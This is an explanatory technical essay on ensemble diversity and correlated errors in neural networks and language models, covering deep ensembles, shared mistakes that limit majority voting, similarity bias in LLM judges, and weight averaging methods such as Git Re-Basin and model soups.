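Diversity can be useful in an ensemble even if knowledge that only one network has is mostly noise, as Liang and colleagues regard it, because averaging cancels unshared errors and keeps shared ones. If the unshared part of each network is noise, an ensemble removes much of it. If the networks share a shortcut, such as using the bird feeder to recognize a hummingbird, the ensemble keeps the shortcut. Whether more agreement inside the networks helps or hurts therefore depends on whether what they share is right.

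Averaging can preserve correct knowledge that only one network has if the others have low confidence in their wrong answers. Suppose five networks each split their probability between the right species and the same wrong one. If one network gives the right species 0.9 and the other four give it 0.45, the average is 0.54, so the ensemble is right, although a majority vote would be wrong. If the other four give it 0.35, the average is 0.46 and the ensemble is wrong too.

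### Separate training runs and cheaper substitutes

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to get varied predictions from a single run by perturbing the final weights, switching off random units, or reusing weights saved earlier in training. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared such methods with separate runs from different starting weights. The single-run methods often produced networks with quite different weights but similar predictions, while the predictions of separately trained networks with the same accuracy differed more.

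Separately trained networks also disagreed more than networks from a single run when shown unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions are identical. It was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for weights saved during one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of sampling around one solution. Disagreement is useful on such images because it makes the averaged prediction less confident.

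Their explanation is that training from a new starting point leads to a different function, while samples around one solution stay close to the same function. They also traced curved paths through weight space from one trained network to another. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along these paths, but the predictions changed.

In these experiments, the starting weights contributed more diversity than the order of the data, but Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the two. The learning rate may explain the discrepancy, since Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered more at higher rates.

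Mistakes from separate runs are still far from independent. If two ten-class classifiers are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they should disagree on 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1² · 8/9 = 18.9% of images. Summers and Dinneen's networks were about that accurate but disagreed on only 10.7%.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single, wider network. They used the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (lower is better). The ensemble and the wider network both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar images. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81.

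For the Brier score, where lower is better, the benefit of averaging exactly equals the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes. Suppose the right answer is "cat", the only alternative is "dog", and two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble gives "cat" 0.7 and scores 0.18. The gain of 0.08 equals the variance, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the two classes. This gain is relative to the members' average score, and the better network alone would have scored 0.02 on this image.

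Ensembles perform better on unfamiliar data than their individual members do, but Abe and colleagues did not find the special robustness that many researchers had hoped diversity would bring. On shifted images, an ensemble did no better than one would expect from a single network with the same performance on ordinary images. Mixing architectures did not change this.

But a larger network is not always better than an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that when the memory budget is large enough, splitting one wide network into several thinner, independently trained ones improves performance. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard.

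Ensembles make predictions depend less on the seed, but a small one may not settle a borderline case. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that two ensembles of the same size, from the same training procedure, can give different labels near a decision boundary. For example, suppose networks give an applicant an average probability of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and the cutoff is 0.5. If the probabilities are normally distributed, two single networks disagree on the decision 49% of the time. Two ensembles of five networks still disagree 44% of the time, and two ensembles of a hundred disagree about 4% of the time.

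### Do different activations mean different errors?

Inconsistency between networks affects an ensemble only weakly, judging by an experiment that trained networks to differ internally. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 one after another. They penalised each new network if a linear map could predict its activations at a chosen layer from those of the earlier networks. At intermediate layers, the activations became almost completely dissimilar, with little loss of accuracy.

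They measured how much the networks' errors overlapped with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. For pairs of networks, κ fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46. If both networks are 95% accurate, a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 means that the share of images only one gets right rises from 4.6% to 5.2%. The accuracy of five-network ensembles rose from 95.94% to at most 96.13%, which is about 19 more correct answers on 10,000 test images.

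Similar activations don't guarantee similar predictions either. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied ImageNet networks trained to resist adversarial examples. As this resistance increased, the networks' last hidden layers became more alike, but the networks' predictions agreed less. By three of four similarity scores, activations were slightly more alike on images where the networks disagreed than on images where they agreed.

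The disagreement seems to have come from the final classification step. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that step with a newly trained linear classifier, the networks agreed more, even though they became less accurate. Lower accuracy usually leaves more room for disagreement, so the drop in accuracy can't explain the increase in agreement.

Differences in training are a better guide to differences in errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 ImageNet models. Errors overlapped most when two models differed only in their starting weights, and progressively less when they also differed in training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. An ensemble of a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained model with 75.5% accuracy reached 83.4%.

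Part of that gain came from specialisation. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Each also tended to be more confident when it alone was right, so averaging often favoured the correct answer. Adding only weaker models, with accuracies below 78%, to one with 82.9% raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%. Some of these models had learned from much larger datasets, so the ensembles also drew on more data.

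### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

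Independent models can agree on wrong answers more often than they would by picking at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistakes and the others 15% each, two independent models agree on 0.7² + 2 · 0.15² = 53.5% of their joint mistakes. The 60% agreement therefore isn't proof that the models reason alike. But shared mistakes affect a majority vote in the same way whatever their cause.

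*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a stricter score called CAPA. It has the same form as κ but counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. For two models that are 90% accurate on questions with four options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1²/3 ≈ 0.813. If they actually agree 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.46. Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with capability.

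Later studies found that correlated errors severely limit voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

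m / [1 + (m − 1)·r] = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, an ensemble of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. When several missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
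| Sentence pairs, main dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The first three rows are from Kohli. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because picking the best model required knowing the right answers. On the main dataset, the nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the vote still beat a model chosen at random, but it fell far short of the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent voters.

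Averaging numerical answers has the same limit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the variance formula, averaging three such models leaves 85% of a single model's error variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it would leave 47%.

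*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of unknown quantities. Models tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. Removing the questions with suspect answers in the key changed the shared error by only about 5%, so faulty answers were not the main reason for it.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and still fail together at very different rates. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions:

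| Question | Wrong models in group 1 | Wrong models in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the majority is wrong on three questions in group 1 and on only one in group 2. A system that picked a correct model whenever there was one could answer every question in group 1, but it would still miss question 1 in group 2 because every model gets it wrong.

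Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and measured how often whole groups fail. In one test, all 67 models missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no method that selects one of their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would miss only 2.3%. However, the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

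Choosing more varied models slightly reduces an ensemble's errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar models were by compressing their responses to the same open-ended prompts in pairs. Responses with similar structure compress better together than apart. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they used this measure to select varied groups of five from 38 models. The selected groups' majority answers were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

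### When one model judges another

Correlated errors also distort evaluation, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the mistake as correct. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and another model answers 60% correctly, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts the answers that match its own, or 55% + 5% = 60%, which equals the model's true accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge accepts 64%. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves in this way, especially models from the same company.

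*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same bias across nine judges and 39 models. The correlation between a model's CAPA similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of this is because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

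Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. The same researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

Using judges from several families reduces some biases. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that mixing families is not enough to make errors independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within families of vision-language models and 0.53 between them.

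Lower correlation may also do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the joint rate to 6.8%. In experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe.

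These probes read the models' activations instead of their answers, which might have revealed differences not visible in the answers. They reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25), so the improvement came from greater accuracy rather than greater independence.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

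### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble of five networks runs all five on every input. Averaging their weights would produce a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member, but the networks' units must correspond. Averaging can destroy a solution even when two networks compute the same thing, as in the XOR example with swapped units.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, addressed this by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. This makes the weights of the swapped XOR networks identical, so their average still computes XOR. They also connected two independently trained CIFAR-10 ResNets by a straight path through weight space with no rise in loss. They argue that reordering often brings most good solutions into what is nearly a single low-loss region, but they also give a counterexample.

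Reordering can't help if the networks solve the task in incompatible ways. Averaging the "difference" and "counting" networks for XOR, unit by unit in the order given earlier, produces units max(0, a) and max(0, b − 0.5). The output is the first minus half the second:

| Inputs (a, b) | Correct output | Average of predictions | Network with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
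| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Swapping the units before averaging only moves one of the errors from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Averaging the predictions works without any alignment.

Experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are often already aligned. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging the weights of several such networks often gives a better model than picking the best one, with no extra computation when the model is used. Averaging is less safe when the fine-tuned models fall into separate groups that generalise differently.

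Merging many independently trained networks is harder than merging two. Git Re-Basin's method for more than two networks aligns each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a poor network, because its members are not yet aligned. It proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results in pairs, so eight networks take three rounds. This needs more computation than the original method.
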